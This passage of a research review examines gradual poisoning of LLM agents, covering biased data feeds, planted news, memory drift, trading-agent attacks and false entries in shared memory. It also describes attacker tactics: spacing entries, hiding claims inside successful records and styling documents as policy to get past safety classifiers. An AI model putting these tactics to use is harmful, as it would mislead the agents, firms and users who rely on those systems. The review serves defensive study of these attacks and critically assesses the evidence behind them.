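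The average shift was about five percentage points, and the model's usual verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. On items where a model gave the same verdict every time in a fresh conversation, the average shift was 4.1 points, compared with 13.5 on the items where its verdicts varied most.

The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit interprets the results as a pull towards "no", with negative histories having the stronger effect. But the average score of −0.113 after mostly negative histories means, by the paper's own formula, that "no" became less common. In a follow-up with two models on the code items, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of history.

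Balanced histories, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", produced an average score of −0.101, almost the same as the mostly negative ones. Much of the shift may therefore come from having any earlier verdicts in the context, whether positive or negative. In the same two models, a history of general-knowledge questions had a much smaller effect than a balanced history of verdicts. *AMEL* is good evidence that irrelevant history can change a close decision, but weaker evidence that an attacker could choose the direction of the change.

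### Emphasis without falsehood

Framing changes which facts stand out without requiring any false statements. A news supplier could report a company's renewed contract and new manager but leave out a lost customer. Each item would pass a fact check, but together they would mislead.

Splitting a text into separate entries can change its influence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words as either one record or four, then compared the probabilities of two prepared, opposing answers to a question. When the text came from a single document, splitting it into four records raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect had the same direction in a control that kept the number of slots and prompt length constant. A supplier could therefore gain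 influence by publishing one true story as four short notes. In this study too, the models read all the records at once.

To look for a broader framing effect in their reading task, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question and tested whether the text still changed the answers. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90.0% of its answers shifted with the full text and 83.3% to 90.0% shifted with sentences removed. The researchers attribute the remaining effect to the text's overall framing.

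That explanation is plausible but not well tested. The percentages appear to be based on 30 cases (three texts, each combined with ten questions), so one case changes a result by 3.3 percentage points. A text can also argue for a political position in sentences that a similarity search does not connect with the question. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would need to compare two sets of notes that contain the same true facts and differ only in order or emphasis.

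True but irrelevant information can also mislead a model. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark built from 105 work tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance. In each task, the agent's memory contains five or six harmless anecdotes about the user's private life that all show the same trait, such as impatience or thrift. In one task, the agent must choose how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge, and its memory includes the fact that the user likes to skim novels.

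The researchers measured the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without any memories. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 38% to 83% with the slanted anecdotes and from 5% to 12% with neutral ones of similar length and style. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activations they could inspect, the anecdotes had an effect in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. The memories seem to have worked more like an unstated instruction than like evidence about the task.

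MEMDRIFT measures worst cases, because another model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Shared vocabulary between the anecdotes and the tool settings also explains part of the result. When Dabas and colleagues used anecdotes written for other tasks, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problem affects real tools as well as invented ones. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 public tools as susceptible, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others.

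Nobody planted these memories, so the benchmark does not test either kind of attack. The researchers also varied the share of slanted memories and found that a small share could produce nearly the full effect. In a set of five or six memories, a small share may be a single anecdote, so an attacker who exploited this would need only a delayed plant.

### Does the shift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in a conversation levels off instead of growing without limit. They compared three small or medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1, their reference for good behaviour. At each turn they measured the KL divergence $D_t$, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from GPT-4.1's. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while new instructions pushed it towards a casual one. In another, it played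 a customer with a fixed goal.

Divergence went up and down over eight to ten turns but showed no steady growth. In the customer task, reminders of the goal lowered the average by 6% to 12%. The researchers also fitted a line to the changes between turns:

$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so $D^*$ was 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope $b$ as a force that pulls the model back.

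Random variation around a constant would fit the data equally well without such a force. Most of the slopes were close to −1, and at exactly −1 the equation reduces to $D_{t+1} = a$, so the next value does not depend on the current one. Slow growth would also be hard to detect with only about eight turns per conversation. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is a larger problem for studying poisoning, because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test. If false content shifted both models equally, the divergence between them would not change.

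The other experiments each increased something different:

| What increased | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a false report | 1 to 10 | Peak at three for two small models; level from five for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Earlier verdicts, 90% of them the same | 5 to 50 | Flat |
| Rounds of persuasion | 2 to 10 | Stated answers changed early; behaviour kept changing |
| Political text | 5,000 to 80,000 tokens | Growing shift for conservative texts; mostly early for progressive ones |
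| Share of slanted memories | 0% to 100% | Near the maximum at a small share |

*AMEL*'s flat curve is the clearest case of saturation, but it applies only to longer histories with the same slant. *AMEL* increased the number of verdicts while keeping 90% of them on one side, so the curve should be flat if a model responds to the proportion of one-sided entries. An attacker who adds one-sided entries to an honest log raises that proportion, and *AMEL* did not test gradual increases in it. It also has no data for fewer than five verdicts, where most of the change seems to happen. In the follow-up on probabilities, Llama 3.2 3B still shifted further between 5 and 50 verdicts.

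Temkit also placed five one-sided verdicts among 45 balanced ones and found about the same shift as with 50 one-sided verdicts. He concludes that any five are enough to produce the shift. However, balanced histories alone had produced shifts of a similar size in the same two models on the same items, so the five one-sided verdicts may have had no effect.

The experiments suggest that a model's stated answers change early and then level off, at least within one conversation. Behaviour may keep changing for longer, as it did under persuasion, but the evidence for this comes from two models and at most ten rounds.

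### What a ceiling means for a patient attacker

To include saturation in the earlier arithmetic, suppose that each repetition carries only 80% of the weight of the one before it. Together, the repetitions then never carry more weight than five at full strength, because $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$. A belief that starts at 10% levels off at 21.7%, however long the attacker continues. For the belief to pass 50%, each repetition would have to carry about 92% of the weight of the previous one.

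A close decision is much easier to change. With the same 80% rule and a starting belief of 40%, the third repetition raises the belief above 50%. Because repetition has a saturating effect, an attacker has reason to choose targets carefully, such as a company whose score is already just below the firm's threshold for buying. Repetition can change the agent's decision only if the ceiling lies above the level at which the decision changes, and in that case a few entries are enough. The attacker would still benefit from spacing out those entries so that they don't arrive as a suspicious cluster.

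An attacker has two likely ways around the ceiling. The first is to vary the content. A new contract, a new manager and a favourable review are separate facts, so the discount for repeating one might not apply to the others. The second is to let the effect carry over from one task to the next. Suppose the analyst agent saves its view of the company after each task, starts the next task from that view, and gives the new batch of notes full weight again. Under the 80% rule, belief could rise from 10% to almost 22% in the first task, 41% in the second and 63% in the third, even before counting any credibility the saved view gains from being stored. The experiments on growth each measured the effect within a single prompt or conversation, so they do not show whether it would still level off if views carried over between tasks.

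## Misleading data feeds and the agents that act on them

A data supplier can avoid the ceiling that limits repeated claims, because each day's figure is new evidence even when it is slightly wrong. Suppose the imaginary investment firm subscribes to a feed that estimates a retailer's year-over-year sales growth every trading day. Sales have not actually changed. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the supplier, who owns the retailer's shares, adds 1 point to every figure.

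The data agent copies each figure into the research log. A reading of 6% instead of 5% looks ordinary, because genuine readings often fall between −10% and 10%. After 100 trading days (about five months), the analyst agent averages the figures and finds growth of about 1%. Averaging has cancelled most of the random error, so this growth looks statistically significant. The analyst agent raises the company's score from 66 to 71, and the trading agent, which buys at 70, places an order. All three agents handled their data correctly, and no single figure was wrong enough to change the score.

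### Why more reports can strengthen an error

Let $\mu$ be the true value, $b$ the bias that all the reports share, and $\varepsilon_i$ the random error of report $i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the random errors are independent, then:

$x_i = \mu + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{standard error of the average of } n \text{ reports} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$

Averaging shrinks the random error but leaves $b$ untouched. When the true value is zero, the average therefore settles at $b$, and its expected distance from zero, measured in standard errors, keeps growing:

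$z = \frac{b}{\sigma / \sqrt{n}} = \frac{b\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$

In the example, $b = 0.2\sigma$, so 100 reports give $z = 0.2 \times 10 = 2$. The last column of the table shows how often a 95% confidence interval, calculated without knowledge of the bias, would contain the true value.

| Reports | Standard error | Expected distance from zero | Intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 0.2 standard errors | 94.5% |
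| 25 | 1 point | 1 standard error | 83.0% |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 2 standard errors | 48.4% |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 4 standard errors | 2.1% |

More data therefore makes the analyst agent more confident in a false conclusion. This differs from counting copies as separate evidence, because the reports' random errors are independent. An agent that discounted every duplicate would still be wrong.

More feeds help only if they do not share the bias. If the firm bought three feeds that all had the same 1-point error, perhaps because they resold the same survey, the false growth would reach two standard errors after 34 days instead of 100. If only one of the three were biased, the average bias would fall to a third of a point, and it would take 300 days to reach that level. Taking the median instead of the average would not help if most of the feeds shared the bias.

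### Planted articles in a news feed

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how the number of planted articles affects forecasts of real events. They used 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from prediction platforms, on topics such as sport, politics and finance. The forecasters, which all ran on small open models, searched 17.4 million news articles, using only those collected before each question's cut-off date. They then rated the articles for relevance, summarised the best ones and estimated a probability. The planted articles were available all at once rather than added gradually. Nobody traded on the results.

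The main measure was how often planted false articles pushed a forecast from below 50% to above it. One article did this for 56% of the eligible questions, three for 70%, five for 74% and ten for 89%. Some of the change had other causes, since repeating the forecasts with no planted articles flipped about 12% of them, and adding five balanced articles flipped 30% upwards. The upward flip rate was therefore about 44 percentage points higher with five false articles than with five balanced ones.

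The planted articles' share of the evidence also mattered. They scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 on the relevance check, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles, because they addressed the question directly. One forecaster kept up to ten articles, of which an average of 4.1 were planted. A stricter version kept at most five, of which an average of 3.7 were planted, and its forecasts moved further. The stricter version also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Even so, filtering for relevance can increase the share of biased articles rather than reduce it.

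These forecasters were weak even before the attack. With genuine news, the one in the main test had a Brier score (a measure of forecast error) of 0.250, the same as answering 50% every time. Without news, it did better, at 0.159. The experiment is good evidence that planted articles add up within a burst, but stronger forecasters might respond less. It does not show gradual poisoning, because a single article was usually enough.

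### From a false report to a trade

A wrong forecast causes a financial loss only if someone acts on it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this step in about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent, which ran on the older, inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini, used historical market data and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers added one adversarial item before a decision and counted the attack as successful if either the action or the number of shares changed. The main tests therefore simulated short bursts of poisoning, with no real orders.

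False information changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of 3,750 runs, while injected commands did so in 13.8% of 3,000. The agent had no tools, so commands to misuse tools could not work as intended, and excluding them raises the second figure to 16.2%. The gap may be because a command conflicts with the agent's task, whereas a news report is the kind of material the agent is supposed to use.

Success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. A fake panel of technical indicators, the statistics that some traders use to judge price trends, changed the decision in 91% of cases where the agent would have held, but in only 12% where it would have bought. Wang and Saxena reason that the panel could prompt a trade when the agent had planned none, but could not overturn a purchase that the genuine indicators supported.

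How the study counted successes may explain part of that gap. Its example of a fake panel is optimistic about the share price. An agent that was about to buy could believe the panel and still buy, which the study would count as a failed attack. A low success rate for buy decisions therefore does not show that the agent recognised the false data. False reports of a serious event at the company changed 69% of decisions to hold and every decision to buy.

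In a smaller test on three stocks, the researchers added up to 240 other headlines to the feed, and the false item still changed every decision. These headlines were general market commentary, however, and none contradicted the false item. Genuine reports about the same company would be a harder test for the attack.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether the stated source matters. In Lu and Zhang's study, forecasts moved by almost the same amount whether the planted articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. In Wang and Saxena's test of one claim on one stock, removing the attribution cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. That result comes from few runs, but it suggests that an agent can respond to signs of credibility without checking whether they are genuine.

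Newer models remained vulnerable. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks, about the same as GPT-4o. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of cases when the false item appeared as an ordinary headline, but never when the researchers labelled the item as adversarial.

### Fake news alongside real prices

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) followed trading agents for a simulated month. The agents started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large US stocks at historical prices, without fees. An adaptive agent chose which tools to use and when, while a procedural agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade. The researchers replaced news and social media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs but left the prices unchanged.

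| | Adaptive, no added news | Adaptive, real news | Adaptive, fake news | Procedural, fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% | 0.99% |
| Average share of capital invested | 74.58% | 84.25% | 68.84% | 26.94% |
| Largest share in one stock | 39.17% | 79.66% | 77.13% | 19.24% |

The fake news seems to have more than cancelled the benefit the adaptive agent got from reading news. The agent also put most of its money into one stock when it read real news, so the fake news did not cause that. The table gives one result for each condition, without a margin of error, so chance could explain some of the differences in return.

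Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent's fixed sequence of steps partly protected it, and they describe its 5.83% return as close to its result without an attack. That comparison is doubtful because the agent's returns without an attack were 0.91% and 0.99% elsewhere in the paper. The agent also invested only about a quarter of its capital, which would limit its losses whether or not it believed the news. To isolate the effect of the fake news, the researchers would need to run the same agent with genuine news under the same conditions.

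The fake news continued throughout the test, but it consisted of conspicuous events instead of small biases. *TradeTrap* therefore studied an attack closer to a series of bursts than to gradual poisoning.

A supplier can also mislead an agent by adding commentary to correct numbers. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. One attack added a sentence about weak demand to one agent's market data, although demand had not changed. With the open model Gemma 2 9B, average profits across the firms fell from slightly below the level expected under normal competition to far below it. The misled agent's prices also affected the other firms, whose agents received unaltered data. The size of the effect varied widely between models. The attack used a fixed sentence, so the study did not test whether milder comments could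 build up to the same effect.

### Errors in prices and account records

Yan and colleagues also took control of the tool that supplied prices and news. The tool worked normally until a chosen date, when it reported that Microsoft's and Apple's shares had fallen by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day, the tool reported a full recovery and the agent sold everything. On the third day, the agent did nothing because it wrongly concluded that it still held the Apple shares. This attack was sudden and took place in a simulated market, and a simple limit on daily price changes could have caught it. The 1-point bias in the running example would pass such a limit.

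Another of their tests comes closer to accumulation. They made the agent's own account report the same false holding at every decision, while the simulated market recorded its real trades. The procedural agent always saw shares it could sell, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed it to sell borrowed shares, it built up a bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its starting capital.

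The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero and kept buying. The attack had taken away its control over how much it bought, but the market happened to rise, so its return increased from 7.81% to 9.83%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only its profits.

The test does not meet the definition of gradual poisoning because each false reading was badly wrong, although the readings were sustained and each decision added to the damage. The attacker also needed access to the agent's account data, which an outside news or price supplier would not normally have. The results are mainly useful for showing how a constant error can produce a growing loss when the agent acts on it repeatedly.

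### Do trading systems check their sources?

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems, suggests that published designs have few defences against misleading feeds. Wang and Saxena, who also wrote *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave full credit on source checks only if a system recorded where its information came from and confirmed it with a second source. None did both. Seven papers described no relevant control. The other eight earned partial credit, six for methods such as voting, ranking or debate, and two for using selected or simulated data.

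The ratings are based on papers, and a system may have controls that its paper omits. When the researchers examined the seven systems with public code, two rose from no credit to partial credit for source checks, so all seven had at least partial credit. A system with partial credit may still have little protection against a shared bias, since a vote among agents that read the same feed does little to expose it.

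Having agents review one another can still stop a conspicuous false report. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team. The attack changed the single agent's decision in 75% of cases. The rate was 28% for a chain similar to the imaginary firm's, 9% when three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views before another agent traded, and 74% when the analysts debated one another instead.

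All the analysts in the most resistant team read the same feed. They could check a dramatic claim against genuine prices and indicators, but they would have no comparable data for detecting a small bias in the sales figures they all used.

Checking a second source also fails if that source copies the first. In the review, Wang and Saxena measured how three newer models responded to a fake headline, then simulated one hour of trading by agents that followed those response rates. The agents' trades could move the price in this market, unlike in the tests with historical prices. A single headline caused a crash of at least 5% in every run with 400 agents. Requiring a second source prevented the agents from causing a crash. But when the check failed for half of them, as could happen if another outlet repeated the story, 88% of runs still crashed. Because the attack was sudden, the simulation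 shows the danger of many agents reading one feed but not the effect of a slow change in that feed.

### Longer campaigns

The longest campaign in these studies, in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, lasted two months. Wang and Saxena had their agent trade six stocks day by day at historical prices, with $10,000 of its own and the option to borrow another $10,000. A single false item changed the final balance by only about $30 to $125 on average. A repeated optimistic attack left the agent $1,309 richer on average than it would have been with no attack, but most of that gain came from one stock. A repeated pessimistic attack left it $309 poorer.

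The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but not whether they made money, which depended on the market. The campaign was sustained, but each item was meant to change a decision by itself, so it was a series of single injections rather than gradual poisoning.

None of the trading experiments took place in a real market, although agents now trade real money. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. The best-known real case involving false information and automated trading was a sudden attack rather than gradual poisoning, and it happened in 2013, years before agents based on language models began to trade. Hackers posted one false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

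None of these studies tests a small bias applied over weeks. A suitable test would run the same agents twice, once with unaltered figures and once with a constant error too small to change any single decision, and compare their trades. Two months would be too short, because after about 42 daily reports, one per trading day, the bias in the running example would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. A test of that length could find no effect even if the agents would have made the false trade three months later.

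## How a false entry gains authority in shared memory

A biased sales figure reaches the research log under the supplier's name. The analyst agent bases a view of the retailer on that figure and saves the view, which later searches return as the firm's own assessment. An agent that distrusts the supplier sees less reason to distrust this assessment, even though it rests on the same figure and has no additional support.

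To influence a later task, a false entry must pass four stages. The system must store it, and its meaning must survive any summarising or merging. A later search must then retrieve it, and the agent that reads it must act on it. As in the tests of sleeper memory poisoning, the overall success rate is the product of the stage rates, so an entry with a 90% chance at each stage would succeed about 66% of the time. Most studies count storage and survival as one stage because they inspect the memory only after the system has processed the entry.

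### Storage, rewriting and retrieval

Yang and colleagues used *MemoryDojo* to compare these stages in five memory systems. They planted one hostile instruction in a tool result during the first task of a series, then let the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, continue without further interference. Each of the 93 series had 3 to 35 tasks. The table shows the results from before the researchers refined the instruction's wording.

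| Memory system | What a search mainly returns | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals the agent acted on | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts and the sessions behind them | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | Core notes and past conversations | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
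| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | Relationships between people and things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The instruction counted as stored even if only a fragment of it remained. Mem0 often stored none of it, possibly because a language model keeps only a list of facts from each session. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but seldom returned it. In one banking run, Graphiti's store held the instruction word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts that left it out. In Memora, a search could find a harmless fact and then add the full record of the session it came from, including the instruction.

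Better wording helped the attacker mostly by making the agent more likely to act on a retrieved instruction. After another model revised the instruction using feedback from practice runs, the share of later tasks affected in Letta rose from 15.3% to 46.3%. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the share of retrievals the agent acted on rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

Honest entries already in a memory offer some protection against a false one. In longer series that mixed several kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. The share of later tasks affected fell in every system, from 8.4% to 5.3% in Memora and from 14.3% to zero in Letta. A firm's years-old research log would hold far more, so experiments that start with an empty memory may overstate what a single false entry can do. An attacker facing a full log would have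 reason to write several. However, *MemoryDojo* tests only delayed plants, and Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work.

### How an entry loses its source

Suppose an attacker has compromised the imaginary firm's data agent. In a task about one retailer, the data agent writes an accurate note and adds a false remark about how to value a second retailer. The analyst agent has no use for the remark and produces a sound view of the first retailer. The log saves the whole exchange as a success. A month later, the analyst agent searches for the second retailer and finds the remark in a record marked as a success, even though the original task never tested the remark.

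A false entry can also gain authority from its format. If someone uploads a document that looks like the firm's own policy, and the store keeps no record of who uploaded it, agents have little basis for telling it from real policy. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this a "trust laundering chain".

Summarising can remove the record of where information came from, even when the system labels the original correctly. If the data agent summarises an outside document, the store may list the summary as internal work. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own defence, which labels external documents.

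Labels can also disappear between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a security system that tracks which data came from untrusted sources, on 110 combinations of document and model. FIDES kept its labels in each session's temporary state. In 101 combinations, the label was gone by the second session and the attack then succeeded.

### A false claim inside a successful record

In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), Ahn and Chang tested the kind of attack in the two-retailer example. Their attack, MIMPA, assumes a malicious team member who cannot write to the memory directly. In MINJA, the method from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker was an ordinary user, and in sleeper memory poisoning the attacker was an outsider.

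Three agents, all running on the small model gpt-5.4-nano, answered multiple-choice questions as a team. In the first round, each agent answered alone. In the second, each read the other two answers and could revise its own, and the majority answer became the team's answer. Each run had ten questions followed by a target question. The memory started empty, and whenever the team got a question right, the system saved the full discussion. Before each question, all three agents received the three saved discussions most similar to it.

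The attacker knew the order of the questions, which one was the target and the wrong answer it wanted the team to give, but not the right answer. It could plant a false claim during up to three of the ten earlier questions, and it chose the ones most similar to the target. It answered those questions honestly and added a false claim that applied only to the target, so the team still answered correctly and the system saved the discussion. When the target question came up, the attacker pointed to the retrieved record and urged the other agents to follow it.

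Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three tests. MMLU-Pro requires reasoning in many academic subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. The attack success rate counts only the targets that the team answered correctly without an attack. For MMLU-Pro, the stages multiply to:

$98.8\% \times 86.6\% \times 38.0\% \approx 32.5\%$

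Of the 83 targets that counted, the system stored the claim for 82, a search retrieved it for 71, and the team gave the attacker's answer for 27.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Retrieved, if stored | 86.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Influential, if retrieved | 38.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Success of the full attack | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Success with the planted record but no attacker at the target question | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
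| Success when the attacker made the same claim directly, with no planted record | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |

The agents resisted best on MMLU-Pro, probably because they could often work out the answer for themselves. Even so, one agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the retrieved record supported that figure.

A second model, Gemma 4 31B, was harder to persuade in discussion but easier to mislead through memory. Direct claims succeeded in 2.1% to 7.6% of cases, compared with 87.8% to 92.6% for the full attack. With a poisoned record in its context, the model gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before it had read anything from the attacker. With a direct claim and no record, that probability was 0.03 in the second round. An agent that usually rejects another agent's false claim may therefore still accept the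 same claim from shared memory.

### Is the lost source the reason?

Ahn and Chang attribute the gap between the planted record and the direct claim to provenance, meaning that the agents trust the record because it seems to come from the team's own success. This is a plausible part of the explanation, but the two conditions differ in other ways. The honest agents saw the record before they answered, but saw the direct claim only in the second round, after each had chosen an answer. A search could also return up to three records containing the claim. To isolate the effect of provenance, the researchers would need to give the agents the same text at the same moment, presented once as a colleague's unverified remark and once as part of a verified success.

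A smaller problem is that the TruthfulQA questions had only two options, so any mistake by the team counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so some of the 18.1% for direct claims could be ordinary variation between runs.

How much memory helps the attack also depends on how the system organises it. Ahn and Chang repeated the tests with G-Memory, which sorts past discussions into several layers and gives the agents one full discussion and some general lessons. The full attack succeeded in 22.2% of cases on MMLU-Pro, 34.2% on TruthfulQA and 39.5% on MedMCQA. The system still stored the claim about 95% of the time or more, but searches retrieved it in only 51% to 58% of those cases.

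With G-Memory, the planted record alone was less effective on TruthfulQA than the direct claim (13.9% vs. 25.3%). But agents saw the record in only about half the cases, so it may have been about as persuasive as the claim when they did read it. Even then, its effect would be much weaker than in the simple memory.

### Does repeated planting add up?

MIMPA lets the attacker plant the same claim several times, so it could in principle show whether the effect accumulates. Ahn and Chang varied the number of planting opportunities from one to four, using gpt-5.4-nano and the simple memory. The attack succeeded more often on all three tests as the number rose from one to three. A fourth opportunity raised the success rate further on MMLU-Pro and slightly on TruthfulQA, but lowered it on MedMCQA.

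Ahn and Chang's explanation is that each extra attempt improves the chance that at least one useful record is stored and retrieved. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If the attacker picked $K$ of the ten earlier questions at random, the chance of including at least one of the three most similar to the target would be:

$1 - \binom{7}{K} \Big/ \binom{10}{K}$

This gives 30.0% for one question, 53.3% for two, 70.8% for three and 83.3% for four. The attacker in the experiment chose by similarity and did better, reaching 96.0% with three. Planting more would therefore raise the success rate even if agents gave no extra weight to a second or third copy.

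The results for the fourth opportunity fit this explanation. With three opportunities, searches already retrieved a stored claim in 86.6% of cases on MMLU-Pro, 96.4% on TruthfulQA and 100% on MedMCQA. A fourth could therefore improve retrieval most on MMLU-Pro and not at all on MedMCQA, and the gains followed the same order. The extra records seem to have helped mainly by raising the chance that a search would retrieve at least one of them, which would make MIMPA a delayed plant with several tries instead of gradual poisoning. The evidence is thin because it comes from single runs. Comparing targets for which the search returned one, two or three planted records would test this more directly.

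The conditions also favoured the attacker. The memory held at most ten discussions, up to three of which contained the claim, and every search returned three discussions. Results from *MemoryDojo* suggest that a search of a fuller memory would be less certain to retrieve the claim.

Ahn and Chang then tested whether an auditor could catch the attack. The auditor, a larger model called gpt-5.4-mini, read the three discussions chosen for planting and the discussion of the target, and was not told whether the attack had worked. An attack now counted as successful only if the auditor flagged none of the four discussions.

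| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple memory, before and after the audit | 32.5% → 15.7% | 79.5% → 45.8% | 79.1% → 67.2% |
| G-Memory, before and after the audit | 22.2% → 7.4% | 34.2% → 17.7% | 39.5% → 27.6% |

An alarm at the target question comes too late to keep the false claim out of the memory. In the simple memory, the auditor flagged a planting discussion in 27.7% of MMLU-Pro runs and 33.7% of TruthfulQA runs, but in only 3.0% of MedMCQA runs. A false medical claim may look unremarkable to a reader who lacks the knowledge to check it. The auditor read only runs that contained an attack, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An auditor that flagged many honest discussions would be of little use.

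### An outside document that passes for policy

Ahad and colleagues studied an attack that needs only one upload. They set up three agents that gathered policies, analysed them and wrote a report, much like the imaginary firm's chain. All three searched one shared store, which began with 90 genuine documents and saved the agents' reports after each session. The attacker added a document styled as a compliance policy to make the agents include identifiers that real policy prohibits, such as customer or patient numbers.

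The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 on finance and 20 on health records, with five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. On the main model, 65 of the documents increased the rate of violations, by an average of 69 percentage points. For 59 of those 65, the agent cited the false policy as its authority in its written reasoning.

**The effect grew over five sessions.** Ahad and colleagues followed the attack for 20 sessions and report that safety fell to 19.3% of its baseline by the fifth, then stayed flat. If $v_t$ is the share of outputs that break the rule at session $t$, their measure is:

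$S_t = \frac{1 - v_t}{1 - v_0}$

The baseline $v_0$ is the violation rate when the false policy is already in the store. If 60% of outputs broke the rule at the start, a score of 0.193 would mean that about 92% did by the fifth session. In this example, most of the harm would have come at once, and only 32 points would have built up gradually. The researchers used only 14 documents for this test, all of which had immediately raised violations by at least 50 points. They took no measurements between the start and the fifth session.

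Ordinary changes in the store do not seem to explain the later growth, because the same measure showed no decline without the false policy. Reports containing the prohibited identifiers may have gone back into the store and served as examples for the next session. The effect would then have accumulated through the agents' own writing, since the attacker wrote only once. To confirm this, the researchers would need to leave the false policy in place and stop saving the reports.

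In the study's detailed results, two of the four safety classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected none of the attacks. The other two flagged some of them. LlamaGuard 3 marked 20% of the final reports as unsafe, and WildGuard marked 30% of the reports and 14% of the uploads. In total, 54 of the 70 documents passed all four classifiers. The study's abstract, however, reports no detections by any of the four at 510 checkpoints, a count that the detailed results mostly give as 508.

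Ahad and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to the policy style. But even when they rewrote five of the documents as blunt instructions, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each caught only one. WildGuard caught four, which is better evidence that the style matters, though the sample is very small.

**Failures caused by a false memory entry can be wrongly attributed to the model.** Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. A firm that finds prohibited data in a report may retrain the model and leave the false policy in the store. The researchers tested three automated methods for finding causes on 64 failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The researchers count the ambiguous results as wrong too, because they assume a firm would respond to them by retraining.

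They also compare these results with the same methods' 53.5% accuracy on ordinary failures. Those methods come from research on identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step, so the 53.5% seems to measure a different task from choosing between a faulty model and a poisoned memory.

The study includes a proof that no audit of the model can tell whether violations come from a false entry in memory or from a misaligned model (one whose training left it with harmful tendencies), because both could produce the same logs. The proof holds only for an auditor who looks at the outputs and ignores what the agents read. The logs in the proof include the retrieved text, so an auditor who read it could find the false policy. An auditor could also test the model with an empty memory. If the violations stopped, the memory would be the likely cause, and counterfactual replay could then narrow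 the search to one entry.

Other parts of the study make its numbers hard to rely on. A text search found the prohibited field in 19.5% of outputs, while a language model used as a judge flagged it in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain the gap by saying that many outputs refer to the identifier without naming the field, but such a reference is not necessarily a leak. The account of how people rated the documents is also inconsistent. A concern score of 5 meant no concern, yet the researchers kept only documents with an average of 2.5 or less. As written, this rule would select the most suspicious documents.

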